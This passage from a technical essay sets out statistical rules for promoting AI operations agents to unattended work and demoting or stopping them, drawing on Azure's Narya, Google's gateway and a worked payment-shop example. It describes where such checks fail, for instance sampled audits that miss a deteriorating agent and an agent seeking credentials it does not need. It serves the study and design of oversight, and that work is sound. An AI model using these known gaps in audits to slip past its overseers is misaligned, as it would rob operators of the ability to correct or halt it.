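so its score does not grow on average. A result called Ville's inequality states that a score like this, which starts at 1 and can't be negative, has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. That holds however often anyone checks.

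This freedom requires little extra evidence. An agent with a perfect record needs 73 cases instead of 59. Each false action must be offset by about 39 more clean cases, so an agent needs 113 cases in total with one false action and 153 with two. The shop should add a case to the score only after enough time has passed for an error to show, perhaps a week for restarts. It should also limit the number of trials, because each new one gives a bad agent another 5% chance of passing.

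Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, use a test of this family and correctly point out that it does not require independent cases. This does not solve the shop's grouping problem, because the guarantee covers an agent whose chance of error is at least 5% in every case, whatever happened before. An agent whose mistakes come in bunches may have a chance of error far below 5% for weeks and then make four mistakes in one evening. The shop should therefore enter one result per group and count the group as false if any restart in it was false.

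### Choosing the rule after seeing the data

A team can also give a bad agent extra chances by changing the action class to fit the record. Suppose 8 of the shop's 10 wrong restarts came within a day of a new release, when a rollback would have been better, and 120 of the 160 cases fell outside those periods. Excluding the day after a release leaves 2 errors in 120 cases, which almost meets the 5% standard. The exclusion makes sense, since new releases often cause faults that a restart hides. But the shop chose it by looking at where the errors were, so it can't use the same cases to show that the exclusion works. It has to adopt the narrower class and start a new trial.

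A team that compares several candidate rules on the same record needs more evidence for each one. With ten rules, a simple correction divides the permitted 5% chance of error equally among them, so each rule needs 104 clean cases, rather than 59, to show a failure rate below 5%.

*Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) uses a less wasteful correction to decide which AI answers can skip human review. One model answers a question and another scores the answer. Each candidate rule sets a minimum score and a maximum number of attempts. Experts grade a set of trial answers, and an exact binomial test eliminates the rules that might let through more than 5% errors. The system then adopts the remaining rule that automates the most work.

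On questions about financial reports, the share of answers released without review rose from 2.50% to 24.17% as the experts graded more answers, with an error rate of about 1.2%. People still handled the other three-quarters of the questions. Simpler rules, which trusted answers with consistently high scores, either broke the 5% limit or automated at most 1.30% of the work. The result suggests that an operator can give an agent more autonomy by collecting more evidence, without changing the agent, although answering financial questions is different from making production changes.

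Taneja and Weber calculate that an operator who applies a 95% standard separately to 100 action classes should expect about five wrong promotions if all the agents are just at the limit. A team with many classes can use a stricter standard for each or accept that some promotions will be mistakes.

### What the record leaves out

An engineer reviewed every case in an approval record. If she caught the bad proposals, a series of completed actions without failures is evidence of her skill as much as the agent's. Taneja and Weber, who make software that checks agents' commands, concede that their records measure the failure rate with review, while the operator needs to know the rate without review. They know of no way to estimate that rate from the records alone.

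The shop can narrow the gap by scoring the agent's original proposals and counting those an engineer rightly refused as false actions. Engineers also have to check each approved restart afterwards before counting it as a clean case, because an unnecessary restart rarely draws a complaint. If they have time to check only ten restarts a week, 299 clean cases will take 30 weeks.

The bound also applies only to the mix of conditions in the sample. If 12 of the 299 clean restarts happened at peak load, the false-action rate at peak could still be as high as 22%. A rare fault that causes one restart in 500 has a 55% chance of not appearing in 299 cases. The shop can wait for more cases of each kind, or keep approval for the conditions it has not yet seen. Keeping approval is usually better, because the December sales peak comes only once a year.

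### Unequal harm and very rare disasters

A plain count of false actions treats a needless restart like one that brings down a site. To weigh them, the shop can multiply the rate of each kind of error by its cost in failed payments. Suppose that a trial of 300 restarts gave these results:

| Kind of error | Times seen | Failed payments each time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restarted a healthy server | 6 | 1 | 6 |
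| Hid a flawed release overnight | 1 | 200 | 200 |
| Overloaded the other servers and stopped the site | 0 | 3,000 | 0 |

The 300 restarts caused 206 failed payments, an average of about 0.7 per restart. One error caused nearly all of them, so a high success rate could easily fail to reflect most of the harm.

The row with no cases is the most important, and the trial provides almost no evidence of how often that failure happens. After 300 restarts without one, the true rate could still be about 1%. That would mean an average of 30 failed payments per restart, or 4,800 in four weeks, which is more than the whole error budget.

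More data would help only slowly. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, examined whether testing could show that software in aircraft and industrial plants was safe enough. For an observer with no prior knowledge, they derived the chance that a system that has run for a time *t*₀ without failure will run for a further time *t*:

*R*(*t*) = *t*₀ / (*t* + *t*₀)

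When *t* equals *t*₀, the chance is one half. If the shop's agent works for a year without stopping a site, it has only an even chance of doing so for another year. Civil aircraft must have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Testing alone would take about a billion hours, or 114,000 years, to give even odds of meeting that requirement.

Engineers already know a great deal about how restarts work before testing an agent, and its developers may have a good record. Littlewood and Strigini accept such evidence in principle but find that it helps less than people expect. If a development method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, the expected chance that it will succeed again is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which is only 92% after ten successes. An observer who starts with a very strong belief in a system's safety can still hold that belief after testing, but the test will have added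 little to it, so the initial belief needs its own scientific basis.

Technical limits that prevent disasters can justify removing human approval, even if the agent's record cannot show that disasters are rare. If the gateway refuses a restart unless at least 90% of the other servers at the site are healthy, and permits only one restart at a time, a mistaken restart might cause at most 50 payments to fail. Even if 1% of restarts were mistaken, a rate the trial could not exclude, an average of 0.5 payments would fail per restart, or 80 in four weeks.

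The gateway is software too, so the same argument applies to it. But its restart rule has only a few conditions, and engineers can send it thousands of forbidden requests in an afternoon to check that it refuses them. They can't test an agent's judgement that thoroughly. A second agent would be a poor replacement for the gateway. When Bhardwaj and colleagues had two copies of one model work in sequence, both copies failed in 90% of the trials in which either one did.

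Simulation has improved since 1993, and an operator could now run 100,000 restarts on a copy of the service. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini acknowledge that faster computers allow far more testing, which leaves the main doubts as whether the simulation is realistic and whether it detects failures. They also correct a common misreading of their earlier paper, which set no fixed numerical limit on what testing can prove. The limit depends on the system and on the evidence people can collect about it.

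For some actions, no technical limit makes a mistake acceptable. Taneja and Weber's product therefore never promotes 13 of its 33 classes of action, including destructive commands and changes to access rights, no matter how few errors they have had. The shop's deletion of storage volumes belongs in the same group.

### The engineers' own error rate

The standards so far compare the agent with a fixed limit, but an operator could instead ask whether it does better than the people it would replace. Engineers make mistakes too, and Zhao and colleagues cite classic studies in which operators' actions were a prominent cause of outages. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of robotic surgery, where a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk to patients because human surgeons often fail.

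Comparing the agent's error rate with the engineers' is fair when both would face the same incidents and their errors would do similar harm. Single restarts mostly meet these conditions, but an agent can repeat a mistake more widely than an engineer. If it misreads a memory graph, it may make the same mistake on every server with a similar graph before anyone wakes up. An agent with the engineers' error rate can therefore cause larger failures unless the gateway limits how often it can repeat an action.

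Engineers may also be the wrong baseline for judging the agent. For restarts, a fixed rule based on memory use could be an alternative. If the rule makes fewer false restarts than the agent, the company should use the rule, even if the agent does better than its engineers. For disasters that neither the engineers nor the agent has ever caused, there are no two rates to compare.

Good data on engineers' performance is hard to find. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* found no study that mainly tracked people's performance over time as they worked with a language-model agent in operations. An operations team can collect its own data in shadow mode, provided the reviewer assesses the engineer's and the agent's decisions without knowing who made which.

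The comparison would take a long time, however. If both make errors in 5% of cases, the shop would need about 1,470 decisions from each, or 37 weeks of restarts, to have an 80% chance of showing that the agent is no more than two percentage points worse. Fewer decisions may be enough if both are compared on the same incidents and tend to err on the same ones.

The decision to promote also depends on what approval achieves. In the previous section's estimate, the engineers stopped 6 of the 10 wrong restarts in four weeks. The 160 approvals took about 13 hours, at five minutes each. If each of those six restarts would have lost one payment, the engineers spent more than two hours per payment saved. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that at high volume, a sampled audit of well-bounded actions catches more errors than approval of each one. This is a good reason not to demand a 0.1% error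 rate for restarts. That reasoning does not apply to failovers, which are rare enough for an engineer to examine each one properly.

### Promotion in Microsoft's cloud network

Malik's paper on Microsoft's Azure network is the most detailed public account of promoting agents to greater autonomy on live infrastructure. Its five levels of autonomy range from an agent that only advises to one that can rewrite its own procedures.

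To move up a level, an agent has to meet thresholds on five metrics for a minimum period. The metrics are the share of incidents it resolves correctly without help, the average time to resolution, the share of its actions that were unnecessary or incorrect, how often the system rolls back its actions, and how often people override it.

Requiring all five measures makes it harder for an agent to pass by doing well on only one, but several are ambiguous. A low override rate may mean that the agent is good or that nobody is paying attention, and a low rollback rate may mean that the checks after each action miss failures. A quick restart that hides a flaw would still improve time to resolution.

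Malik reports that the system resolves over 90% of incidents in well-understood categories by itself, and that it takes unnecessary action in under 5% of cases, none of which affected customers. Resolution times fell from hours to minutes. If these figures are accurate, unattended repair already works at a very large scale for common network faults.

The paper does not give the information needed to check that. It doesn't report the number of incidents or actions, so nobody can calculate a bound. A rate "under 5%" could come from a hundred cases or a million. It also omits the thresholds and the length of the evaluation period, so other operators can't adopt the standard or judge whether it was strict. Malik compares resolution times with those of human-driven work, but there is no comparison group of similar incidents that people handled in the same period, so the agent may have received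 the easier ones.

The 5% figure counts only actions taken when none was needed, although the metric it seems to report also includes incorrect actions, such as replacing the wrong part of a faulty device. The network has about 3,000 incidents a day, according to Malik's other paper. If the agent acted on a third of them, an error rate just under 5% would mean almost 50 needless repairs a day. That may be acceptable if every repair is reversible, but it is different from saying the system rarely makes mistakes.

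The top level raises a further problem, because an agent that rewrites its procedures is no longer the agent that earned the record. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a test for each such change. It takes the average improvement *d*, subtracts a margin *h* for the limited sample and a margin *U* for possible bias in the evaluator, and accepts the change only if

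*d* − *h* − *U* ≥ *δ*

where *δ* is the smallest improvement worth having. At least one main measure has to pass. Every protected measure, such as the rate of false actions, must also satisfy the same formula with −*ε* in place of *δ*, where *ε* is the largest decline the operator will accept. A change that looks good on a handful of incidents therefore fails, because *h* is still large. Malik does not describe how Microsoft tests such changes.

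### A promotion record for server restarts

Other proposals agree that autonomy should depend on evidence for each kind of action, but differ on who decides. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for running scientific computations, requires approval for every submission until there is evidence that the agent can handle that class of action without correction. *Soei* (2026) grants a coding agent a higher level of autonomy for a class of tasks once its scores pass a set of thresholds. *Making Agents More Consistent* (2026) requires a person to authorise each increase in autonomy, and also monitors the reviewers. If they approve within seconds, never open the evidence and reject nothing for three months, the system stops granting permission for unattended work in that area.

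A named person should decide whether to remove human approval, because a score can't show whether the sample left out something important. That person needs the whole case on one page. The record below covers the shop's restarts after the shop narrowed the action class and ran a new trial, in which about 30 restarts a week qualified.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Action class | Restart one payment server that stores no data of its own, while at least 90% of the others at its site are healthy and no payment release has gone out in the past 24 hours |
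| Change requested | From approval to unattended |
| Standard, set before the trial | False restarts in fewer than 5% of groups, with 95% confidence; the sequential score must reach 20 |
| What counts as false | Unnecessary, on the wrong server, or in place of a better remedy; rightly refused proposals count |
| Agent tested | One model version with one set of instructions and guides, unchanged throughout |
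| Cases | 450 restarts over 15 weeks, in 113 groups with a common cause |
| How the shop checked them | An engineer who had not approved the restarts reviewed every group a week later |
| Result | 1 false group, in which the agent restarted a healthy server after a false alert; score 20.3 |
| Harm | 1 failed payment; no severe error seen, but a rate of up to 3% of groups remains possible |
| Limits that hold regardless | The gateway permits one restart at a time, one per server per hour and ten a day |
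| Engineers' own record | 2 false groups in 60 during shadow mode; too few to show a difference |
| Conditions not covered | The December sales peak and any period with a site out of service; both keep approval |
| Supervision afterwards | Audit of a tenth of restarts; a message whenever the same server needs a second one |
| Decision | Promote; signed by the head of the payments team; valid for six months or until the model, its instructions or the service's design changes |

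## Acting before anything has failed

The shop's promotion record counts an unnecessary restart as false, and fewer than 5% of restarts may be false. An agent that acts on forecasts of rare failures could hardly meet that limit, because such forecasts are usually wrong. Preventive action, taken before users notice any failure, can still be worthwhile, but the operator has to judge it by the total harm it prevents.

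An agent that responds to an alert has evidence that payments are failing, but one that acts on a forecast has only a pattern in the telemetry, and such patterns are often harmless. Papapanagiotou and colleagues explain that anomaly detection is difficult at Google because a feature launch or an ordinary shift in traffic can look like a failure.

It is also hard to tell whether a preventive action worked. Suppose the agent restarts a payment server whose memory is filling up, and nothing goes wrong that evening. The restart may have prevented a stall or may have been pointless, and the telemetry looks the same either way. Preventive restarts can hide a fault more thoroughly than restarts after a failure. If the agent always restarts servers before their memory is full, payments never slow down, no alert fires, and nobody looks for the faulty cache that is filling the memory.

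### The rule for acting on a forecast

The decision depends on four quantities:

- *p* is the chance that the machine will fail if nobody acts;
- *L* is the loss if it fails;
- *e* is the share of that loss that the action prevents;
- *c* is the cost of acting, which the operator pays whether or not the forecast is right.

Without the action, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. With it, the operator pays *c* and still expects to lose *p* × (1 − *e*) × *L*. Acting is better when

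*c* + *p* × (1 − *e*) × *L* < *p* × *L*

which simplifies to

*p* × *e* × *L* > *c*

The agent should therefore act when *p* is above *c* / (*e* × *L*).

A hypothetical cloud provider has 10,000 machines, of which 10 fail on an average day. Its forecasting model predicts 60% of the failures and wrongly flags 0.5% of the healthy machines. Each day it flags 6 machines that would fail and about 50 that would not, so *p*, the share of flagged machines that would fail, is 6/56, or about 10.7%. About nine in ten warnings are false, even though the model rarely flags a healthy machine, because healthy machines outnumber failing ones by about a thousand to one.

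When the model flags a machine, the provider can move its customers' work to another one. If one move costs 1 unit, a failure costs 20, and a move prevents 80% of that loss, moving the work is worthwhile when the chance of failure exceeds 1 / (0.8 × 20) = 6.25%. About 6 of the 56 machines flagged each day would fail, or 11%, which is above that threshold. The 56 moves cost 56 units and prevent a loss of 6 × 0.8 × 20 = 96, a net gain of 40 units a day, although about 50 of the moves are unnecessary.

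Forecasts help with supervision because they often come hours or days before the harm, so an engineer can approve an action during working hours without prolonging an outage. But 56 approvals a day, at five minutes each, would take her almost five hours, and she would be looking at machines that still work. The provider learns more by judging the forecasts as a group.

### When acting stops paying

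The gain in this example disappears if a move costs more than about 1.7 units, the average loss each move prevents when *p* is 10.7%. At a cost of 2, the threshold for acting doubles to 12.5%, and the provider loses about 16 units a day by acting on the same forecasts.

Operators can easily overlook how much spare capacity preventive moves take up. Suppose the provider has 400 spare machines and tests each flagged machine for seven days before returning it to service. With 56 machines flagged a day, about 392 are out of service at any time, which is almost the whole reserve. Work from the four machines a day that fail without warning then has nowhere to go. If the wait doubles the loss from each of these failures from 20 to 40, the provider loses another 80 units a day, twice what prevention gains. Spread over the 56 moves, this extra loss raises *c* from 1 to about 2.4 and the threshold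 to about 15%.

The provider could avoid this by estimating *p* separately for different groups of machines, because 10.7% is only an average. Suppose 14 of the 56 flagged machines show strong warning signs and 4 of those would fail, while only 2 of the other 42 would. With *c* back at 1, moving work off the 14 gains 50 units a day, and moving it off the other 42 loses 10. Acting on the 14 alone is more profitable and occupies only 98 spare machines.

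A milder action, such as sending them no new work, may still be worthwhile for the other 42. If that costs 0.1 units and prevents 20% of the loss, it is worthwhile whenever *p* is above 2.5%. With both actions available, the provider should leave a machine alone when *p* is below 2.5%, send it no new work when *p* is between 2.5% and 7.5%, and move its existing work when *p* is above 7.5%.

The rule compares averages, so it should work within the gateway's limits and never replace them. A fault in the forecasting model might flag a thousand machines in one hour, and each move would look worthwhile on its own.

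### Withholding the action at random

The provider can estimate *c* and *L* from its records, but not *e*, because nobody knows which of the machines it acted on would otherwise have failed. It can estimate *e* with a randomised comparison. Whenever the model flags a machine, software randomly decides whether to move the machine's work or leave it in place. Engineers then compare the failures in the two groups.

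Suppose the provider does this for 20 days, with 560 flagged machines in each group. Customers suffer a failure on 60 of the machines left alone and on 12 of the others. The difference of 48 in 560, or 8.6 percentage points, estimates *p* × *e*. This is all the provider needs, because dividing the rule by *L* gives

*p* × *e* > *c* / *L* = 1/20 = 5%

The 95% interval is about 5.7 to 11.4 points, so the evidence supports acting. After ten days, with the same failure rates, the interval would have been 4.6 to 12.6, which includes values too low to justify the moves.

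Leaving 560 machines alone causes 48 more failures, which lose the provider 960 units, but it saves 560 units in moves, for a net loss of about 400. If the provider left only a tenth of the flagged machines alone, it would need about 84 days for an equally precise answer and would lose about 340 units. The smaller share saves little overall, but it puts fewer customers at risk on any one day, and the provider can keep the comparison running to notice if the action stops working.

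Engineers have to count every machine in the group it was randomly assigned to, even if the attempt to move its work failed. Otherwise they would leave out the machines that broke down before their work could be moved, which are the worst ones, and the action would look better than it is. They also have to count any harm to the machines that take on the moved work.

Withholding an action is easiest to justify when nobody knows whether it helps and a failure would be brief and recoverable. It does the least extra harm when capacity is short. If the provider can move work off only 28 of 56 flagged machines, half have to go without anyway, and the provider can run an experiment by choosing at random among machines of similar risk. Withholding is unacceptable when a failure could destroy data, for example if the only disk holding recent orders shows clear signs of wear. In that case the provider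 can compare two protective actions instead.

In *Deoxys*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024) consider large random trials too risky even for choosing between two repairs. Deoxys, their system at Microsoft, acts after a machine has stopped responding, and either reboots it or moves its virtual machines elsewhere. It learns only from past incidents, and those records can mislead. Microsoft's earlier policy moved virtual machines only if a reboot had failed, so moving them would look like the worse choice because it happened in the harder cases. Deoxys uses statistical methods to correct for such differences, but they can correct only for differences that the records contain. Microsoft had 53% less downtime with Deoxys than under the old policy.

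### Narya, Microsoft's preventive system

The strongest evidence on preventive action is six years old and involves no language model. *Predictive and Adaptive Failure Mitigation to Avert Production Cloud VM Interruptions* (Levy, Yao and colleagues, 2020) describes Narya, a system that began running in Microsoft's Azure cloud in June 2019. Narya predicts failures of hosts, the machines that run customers' virtual machines, and chooses an action for each predicted failure.

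Microsoft hoped to prevent cases like one in which a host crashed about 31 hours after a model had estimated its chance of failure at 70%. Nobody had acted on the prediction. The crash took 17 virtual machines offline. A restart failed, and customers waited 74 minutes in all before Azure recreated their virtual machines on another host.

Microsoft predicted host failures with 51 rules written by experts and a machine-learning model. One rule was that two internal processor errors within 30 days mean a host will probably fail. The model used more than 100 kinds of signal, such as disk errors and failed attempts to create virtual machines, and flagged a host if the estimated chance of failure within seven days was above 50%. Microsoft chose seven days because failing hosts looked no different from healthy ones more than a week before they failed.

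About 79% of Narya's forecasts were right, and they caught 51% of the failures of the types it targeted. At those rates, the provider in the example would catch five failures a day and have about one false alarm. To do that, its model could wrongly flag only about one healthy machine in 7,600. A forecaster can therefore avoid most false alarms, but Narya missed about half of the failures it targeted. Its median warning time was 2.44 days.

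**The choice of action** came from a fixed menu:

| Action | Effect on customers |
|---|---|
| Place new virtual machines elsewhere if possible | None |
| Block all new virtual machines, usually for seven days | None directly, but it uses up capacity |
| Move running virtual machines to another host | A brief pause; impossible for some |
| Reload the host's operating system and preserve the virtual machines | A brief pause |
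| Disconnect the virtual machines and restore them on healthy hosts | An interruption |
| Shut the host down for diagnosis | None if it is already empty |
| Do nothing | None unless the host fails |

Before Narya, Azure handled every flagged host the same way. It blocked new virtual machines, moved what it could, waited seven days, forced the rest to move, and sent the host for repair. Engineers could not tell whether another plan would have done better.

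Narya answered that question by running **online experiments** on live hosts. For each type of forecast, it randomly assigned hosts to different plans, which sometimes included doing nothing. A host stayed in the same group if Narya flagged it again, because the second warning probably had the same cause as the first. Narya then counted interruptions on the host and on any hosts that had received its virtual machines. It counted from the moment of the decision so that the results for slow actions would include failures that occurred before those actions began.

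The simpler version of Narya applied the best plan to every host once the difference between plans was statistically significant, which took 12 to 140 days. A second version used a bandit, an algorithm that shifts cases towards the better-looking action while it is still learning. The bandit chose each action with a probability equal to that action's current chance of being the best. Levy and colleagues estimate that using the bandit throughout February and March 2020 would have reduced interruptions by another 14.4%.

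Several results surprised the engineers. Blocking and emptying hosts after a certain disk-controller error brought little benefit at first, even though 85% of these hosts failed within a week. Many failed before their virtual machines could be moved, so in the terms of the rule, *e* was low although *p* was high. A clear benefit appeared only after months of testing, with about 28% fewer interruptions for this type of error, mainly because blocked hosts received no new virtual machines and short-lived virtual machines ended before the failure. In a later trial for the same error, reloading the operating system failed on all 51 hosts where it was attempted.

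For another type of error, the old plan forced the remaining virtual machines off the host after a waiting period. Returning the host to service instead cut interruptions by 25% during the experiment. For storage timeouts, doing nothing looked slightly better until late March 2020, when acting became the better choice. The engineers never learned why, but Narya could adapt because it had kept trying both.

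In March 2020, Narya reduced production interruptions from the hardware failures it targeted by 26% compared with Azure's earlier preventive plan. Narya had been running for 15 months when the paper appeared, and monthly reductions ranged mostly from 20% to 40%. Choosing the best action in each experiment would have achieved a 35% reduction. Because the earlier plan was also preventive, the 26% measures the benefit of choosing actions better, not the benefit of forecasting failures over waiting for hosts to fail.

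Savings measured against an old plan can also rise for the wrong reason. In July 2020, after a firmware update, one rule began to flag many healthy hosts. Measured savings jumped because the old plan would have handled those false alarms badly. Levy and colleagues corrected the figure by assuming that engineers would have fixed the old plan.

Narya still needed people. Outdated rules sometimes flagged many hosts within a short time, so Microsoft limited how many hosts a rule could block in one cluster and added software to detect sudden surges. Engineers also monitored customers' support tickets, because counting interruptions missed some kinds of harm.

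Zhao and colleagues searched the literature up to August 2026 and still found no controlled production result other than Narya's. They attribute the strength of that evidence to Narya's narrow set of actions and safety conditions.

*Azure’s shift-left solution for preventing workload downtime*, by Ozturk, Boyd and colleagues, describes a successor that Microsoft has since built. The system has run since 2024 and covers more hardware, some software faults and the repair of hosts. Its newer bandit models also take the circumstances of each case into account. If Azure can't move a virtual machine, the system warns the customer and gives a deadline for moving it, which leaves the decision to somebody who knows the workload. The post credits the system with over 36% fewer reboots but does not explain the comparison, so the figure is weaker evidence than Narya's experiments.

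### How prevention distorts the data

A preventive system changes the records that engineers use to judge and retrain it. In the provider's fleet, 6 of the 56 machines flagged each day would fail. If moving the work prevents 80% of those failures, customers see about 1.2 a day. Someone who compares warnings with recorded failures will conclude that *p* is about 2%, below the 6.25% threshold, and may switch off a working system.

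Retraining on the same records makes the forecasts worse. The records include machines that had serious warning signs but never failed, so the new model learns that the signs are harmless. It then flags fewer such machines, and the failures return. Counting every action as a prevented failure is the opposite mistake. It would credit the provider with 56 prevented failures a day in a fleet where only 10 machines fail.

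Inspecting machines after the action can confirm forecasts that would otherwise look like false alarms. Narya counted a forecast as right if the host failed from the suspected fault, or if engineers confirmed the fault after Narya had emptied the host. But a confirmed fault might not have interrupted anyone for months, so the 79% may overstate how many hosts would have failed.

Machines left alone in a randomised comparison are a better source, because their records show what happens without prevention. If the provider leaves a random tenth of flagged machines alone, it can count each of them ten times to estimate how often the whole group would fail without prevention. It has to record the probability of each choice when it makes the choice, as Narya did, because that probability determines how many times to count each machine.

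A system that learns from its own choices can also stop trying alternatives too early, and then it gets no data that could correct a wrong choice. When Levy and colleagues simulated the disk-controller experiment without safeguards, the bandit settled on a single action in 27% of runs, and in 19% of those it had chosen the worst one. Narya therefore reserved a minimum share of cases for each permitted action, typically 5% to 10%.

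Scoring actions too early causes a related error, since some preventive actions take weeks to show their effect. Narya waited 10 to 30 days before scoring an action. In a comparison of scoring methods, waiting gave an average improvement of 8.5%, compared with 7.1% when the system scored each action on the day it finished.

### What current agents do without changing production

The preventive features of current infrastructure agents mostly produce reviews and advice. A mistake in these wastes somebody's attention, so *c* is low and weaker evidence can justify the work. These mistakes still add up, because engineers who read fifty useless warnings may ignore the next one.

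**Reviewing releases** is the most direct way to prevent faults like the shop's leaking cache. TechTarget's *AWS AI Agents hone DevSecOps chops amid GitHub troubles* reports that in June 2026 AWS previewed a DevOps Agent feature that automatically tests code before it reaches production. The Ops Agent, which replaced the DevOps Agent in December, also reviews changes before release. Such tests are more useful when run on a realistic copy of production. MarketBeat describes an AWS preview that gives agents isolated versions of a production database with sensitive data hidden. A short test would still miss the slow leak in version 42.

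The reviewer may also share the author's mistakes when both are AI agents. Papapanagiotou and colleagues therefore require Google to isolate the agent that writes code from the one that defines its tests or reviews the result. A blocked release never runs in production, so a team can't tell from its production records whether the reviewer's objection was right. It can find out by running some of the blocked releases on a test copy of the system under realistic traffic.

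**Recommending improvements** draws on past incidents. The DevOps Agent used historical data to suggest better monitoring and more resilient designs, according to Help Net Security's *Amazon sends AI agents into pen testing and DevOps* (2026). Help Net Security's *AWS gives DevOps teams an AI investigator for firewall incidents* gives the example of adding automatic checks on changes to firewall rules. In the shop, an agent could notice that most of the 40 weekly restarts follow certain releases and suggest a memory test before each release. One accepted suggestion like this could prevent more restarts than any forecast, and an engineer can review it without time pressure. Neither article gives figures on how often customers accept the suggestions or whether incidents become rarer afterwards.

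**Detecting outages from user reports** covers failures that have begun without setting off an alert. *Orchestrating Cross Layer Anomaly Detection and Mitigation to Address Gray Failures* (2025) calls these gray failures: the system's own checks miss the problem, but users suffer from it. Google's Detectr, which uses the company's Gemini models, looks for them in social media, support requests and product forums. It works in four stages:

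1. It removes irrelevant posts and sorts the rest into categories.
2. It groups related reports that may describe the same outage.
3. It discards groups that look like noise.
4. It writes a structured report for the team that should investigate.

If the shop's checkout button stopped working on one model of phone, the servers might show no errors, because the failed payments would never reach them. A dozen complaints about the same phone would reveal the problem. Papapanagiotou and colleagues argue that the effort of complaining filters out noise and that the number of complaints shows how serious the outage is.

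Teams in Google's Cloud, Ads, YouTube and Search divisions use Detectr, and it was the main way they learned of many outages. Google credits it with reducing the impact on customers by hundreds of hours in total. That figure depends on when somebody would otherwise have noticed each outage, which is as hard to know as whether a flagged machine would have failed. Google gives no false-alarm rate. Anyone can post a complaint, so an agent that drained a site in response to complaints would let strangers influence production. Detectr leaves the decision to drain a site to the team that receives its report.

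## Taking autonomy back when conditions change

The shop let its agent restart payment servers unattended after a trial of 450 restarts. The trial tested one version of the agent on one design of the service. A change to either can make the agent worse, just as a firmware update made one of Narya's rules worse. Papapanagiotou and colleagues call this model drift and count it among the main challenges of running AI in production.

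The shop therefore needs a way to reverse a promotion, and it should choose one before the agent starts work. HeadTopics' *AWS 재인벤트 2026, 델타항공과 콕스 오토모티브 AI 안전 시스템 공개* (2026) reports that Brittany Doncaster, chief architect at the airline Delta, decides how to stop an agent before switching it on.

| Response | Effect | Triggers at the shop | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop everything | The gateway refuses all the agent's requests | The agent looks for a credential it does not need; several actions do harm within an hour; nobody can tell what state production is in | Any on-call engineer |
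| Demote one action class | Restarts need approval again | Two false restarts in any 50; one severe error; engineers keep reversing the agent's restarts | The gateway, automatically |
| Requalify | A new version has to pass tests before it acts | A new model, prompt, tool, telemetry format or service design; six months since the last promotion | The person who signed the promotion |

Suspicion is enough to stop an agent, because waiting for proof could do serious harm, and an unnecessary stop does little harm if engineers can do the work. Demoting an agent requires a count of its errors, but it can be made to requalify without having made any.

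### Stopping everything now

Google's gateway, Actus, has a "red button" that lets engineers pause every agent action in progress, block new ones, or revoke unattended (L3) permission across the whole fleet. The third option demotes the agents but still lets them investigate and propose actions for people to approve. It suits a large outage in which the agents' diagnoses are useful but nobody wants them to act alone.

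MarketBeat reports that Delta's gateway automatically blocks traffic to an agent within seconds if the agent's evaluation scores cross a threshold. HeadTopics adds that a higher threshold triggers a warning first, and that Delta can block one agent or all of them. The airline's agents change and cancel bookings under human supervision; they don't manage infrastructure. The design would still suit the shop, but blocking traffic to an agent only prevents new work. The shop would also need a way to handle changes that are already half made.

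Stopping halfway can be worse than finishing or never starting. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on industrial plants and aircraft, Bainbridge (1983) recommends automatic shutdown where it is simple and cheap, but points out that other processes, such as an aircraft in flight, have to be stabilised instead. The shop has some processes that can be shut down this way and others that have to be stabilised.

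| Action in progress | What a sudden stop leaves behind | What the gateway should do |
|---|---|---|
| Adding servers | Fewer new servers than planned | Stop |
| Restarting a server | A server that is down | Finish starting it |
| Draining a site | Traffic split between the sites | Keep the split if payments succeed; otherwise restore the old settings |
| Rolling back a release | Two versions running side by side | Finish, unless the versions are known to work together |
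| Failing over the database | Possibly no database that accepts orders | Complete the switch, or reverse it if the standby has taken no orders yet |

The gateway has to do this with fixed scripts, since the agent may be the reason for the stop. It also has to release anything the agent has reserved. Malik describes an agent that locks a network device before working on it. If a stop killed that agent and left the device locked, engineers might be unable to repair it. Malik's system also saves the device's configuration before each change and records the agent's reasoning at key points, which would help an engineer work out how far the agent had got.

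Alerts must go to a person as soon as the agent stops. Otherwise the shop's next stuck server, expected within about four hours, would stay stuck because its alert would go to an agent that is no longer allowed to act.

A switch that revokes an agent's autonomy is easy to build, but knowing when to use it is harder. In October 2025, AWS's engineers left a harmful automatic failover running for more than two and a half hours after monitoring had detected the problem.

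### A demotion rule for restarts

Suppose the shop returns restarts to the approval step after two false restarts in any 50. If the agent's true rate of false restarts is 1% and errors are independent, the chance of at least two in a given block of 50 is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ − 50 × 0.01 × 0.99⁴⁹ ≈ 9%

That is the rule's false-alarm rate per block if the shop considers an agent with a 1% error rate good enough. A threshold of three errors produces fewer false alarms but misses more bad agents.

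| True rate of false restarts | Demoted in a block of 50 after two errors | Demoted in a block of 50 after three errors | Average restarts until two errors fall within 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 1% | 357 |
| 5% | 72% | 46% | 42 |
| 10% | 97% | 89% | 20 |

About 30 restarts a week qualify for unattended work. At that volume, a 9% false-alarm rate per block of restarts would demote a good agent about every 12 weeks. To return under the original standard, the agent would need at least 73 clean groups of restarts, which takes about ten weeks, so it would spend almost half its time at the approval step.

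The rule also depends on somebody noticing every false restart, but the shop audits only a tenth of restarts. Suppose the agent deteriorates until 10% of its restarts are false. The auditor would then see one false restart for every 100 restarts the agent makes, the same number she would see if she checked every restart by a good agent. The rule would take 12 weeks on average to trigger, and the agent would make about 36 false restarts in that time.

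Both problems shrink if the first error in the audit triggers a search of earlier restarts. When the auditor finds a false restart, an engineer checks the 49 restarts before it, which takes about four hours, and the gateway demotes the class if she finds another false one. An agent with a 10% error rate would be demoted after about 100 restarts, or just over three weeks. A good agent would be demoted by mistake about once every 86 weeks.

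Four false restarts with the same cause should trigger a demotion because the agent may repeat the mistake on the next server, even though they count as only one in a promotion trial. The shop should also check other classes of action that rely on the same evidence, since an agent that has started to misread memory graphs may add servers for the wrong reason.

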